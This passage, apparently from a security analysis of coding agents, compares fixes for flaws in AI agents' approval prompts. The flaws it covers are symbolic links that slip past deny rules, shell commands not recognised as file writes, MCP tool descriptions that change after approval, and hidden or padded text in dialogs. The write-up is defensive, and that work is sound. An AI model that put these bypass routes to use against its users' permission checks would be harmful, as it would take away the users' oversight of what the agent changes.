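Vendors haven't applied the argument consistently either. AWS fixed a second flaw in its bulletin, CVE-2026-12957, even though it works only if the user has trusted the workspace. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* describes Claude Code's own failure to account for symbolic links in rules that deny access, which was fixed in version 1.0.120. The difference seems to be that a person clicked "yes" in Wiz's case, while here the link got around a written rule.

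Wiz doesn't claim to have settled whether its finding is a vulnerability. It says a majority of the vendors treated it as one and fixed it, but its own table shows that only three of the six had done so.

Trust in a server is a weaker defence than trust in a folder. The user decides whether to trust a server in Cursor's installation dialog, so they can't have made that decision before the dialog appears. Even if a server's tool descriptions are accurate at approval, they can change later, and Rashidi notes that MCP doesn't require the client to ask again.

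### Which fixes cover more than one case

| Kind of fix | Example | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the missing field | Cursor 1.3 | One field in one dialog | Values too long for the space |
| Resolve the real target | Claude Code, in part since 2.1.129 | Symbolic links, for the tools and commands with the check | Commands that the client doesn't recognize as writes |
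| Make special characters visible | Rashidi's proposal | Invisible characters, wherever the client applies it | Long passages of ordinary text |
| Refuse approval of what the user can't read | Claude Code's list of blocked calls | Any text that doesn't fit on the screen | Short, readable names that mislead |
| Decline the report | Microsoft on Copilot Chat | Nothing | The reported behaviour remains |

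The narrowest fix is to display the missing field. Cursor needed this fix, but it corrected only the installation dialog. A year later, Cursor's separate prompt for tool calls stopped showing the calls' arguments.

Resolving links can address a class of attacks, but only if the client does it everywhere. Adversa AI recommends that clients treat shell commands that copy, move or redirect files as writes, with the same checks as the file-edit tools. The long series of Claude Code fixes suggests that this is a lot of work, because a shell has so many ways to write a file. The client also has to write to the same file it displayed, because the link could change before the user answers the prompt.

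Vulnerabilities involving special characters are easier to fix because one function can process every string before any prompt displays it, including commands, tool descriptions and server names. A developer who puts this function in the shared display code, instead of only in the shell prompt, fixes nearly all instances of the problem rather than one.

Refusing approval when text is hidden covers the most cases of any fix, because it works whether the cause is padding, a small window or a single-line box. Claude Code applies this rule only to calls that its reviewer has already blocked. If the rule had covered ordinary prompts, it would have stopped most of what Checkmarx found, but not the problem Wiz found, where the question was short and fully readable.

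Some protections don't depend on the display. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has offered a setting, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, that makes Claude Code's file-edit tools refuse any path outside the working folders, even if the user approves the edit. The release note lists only those tools, so a shell command that copies a file would still depend on the other checks.
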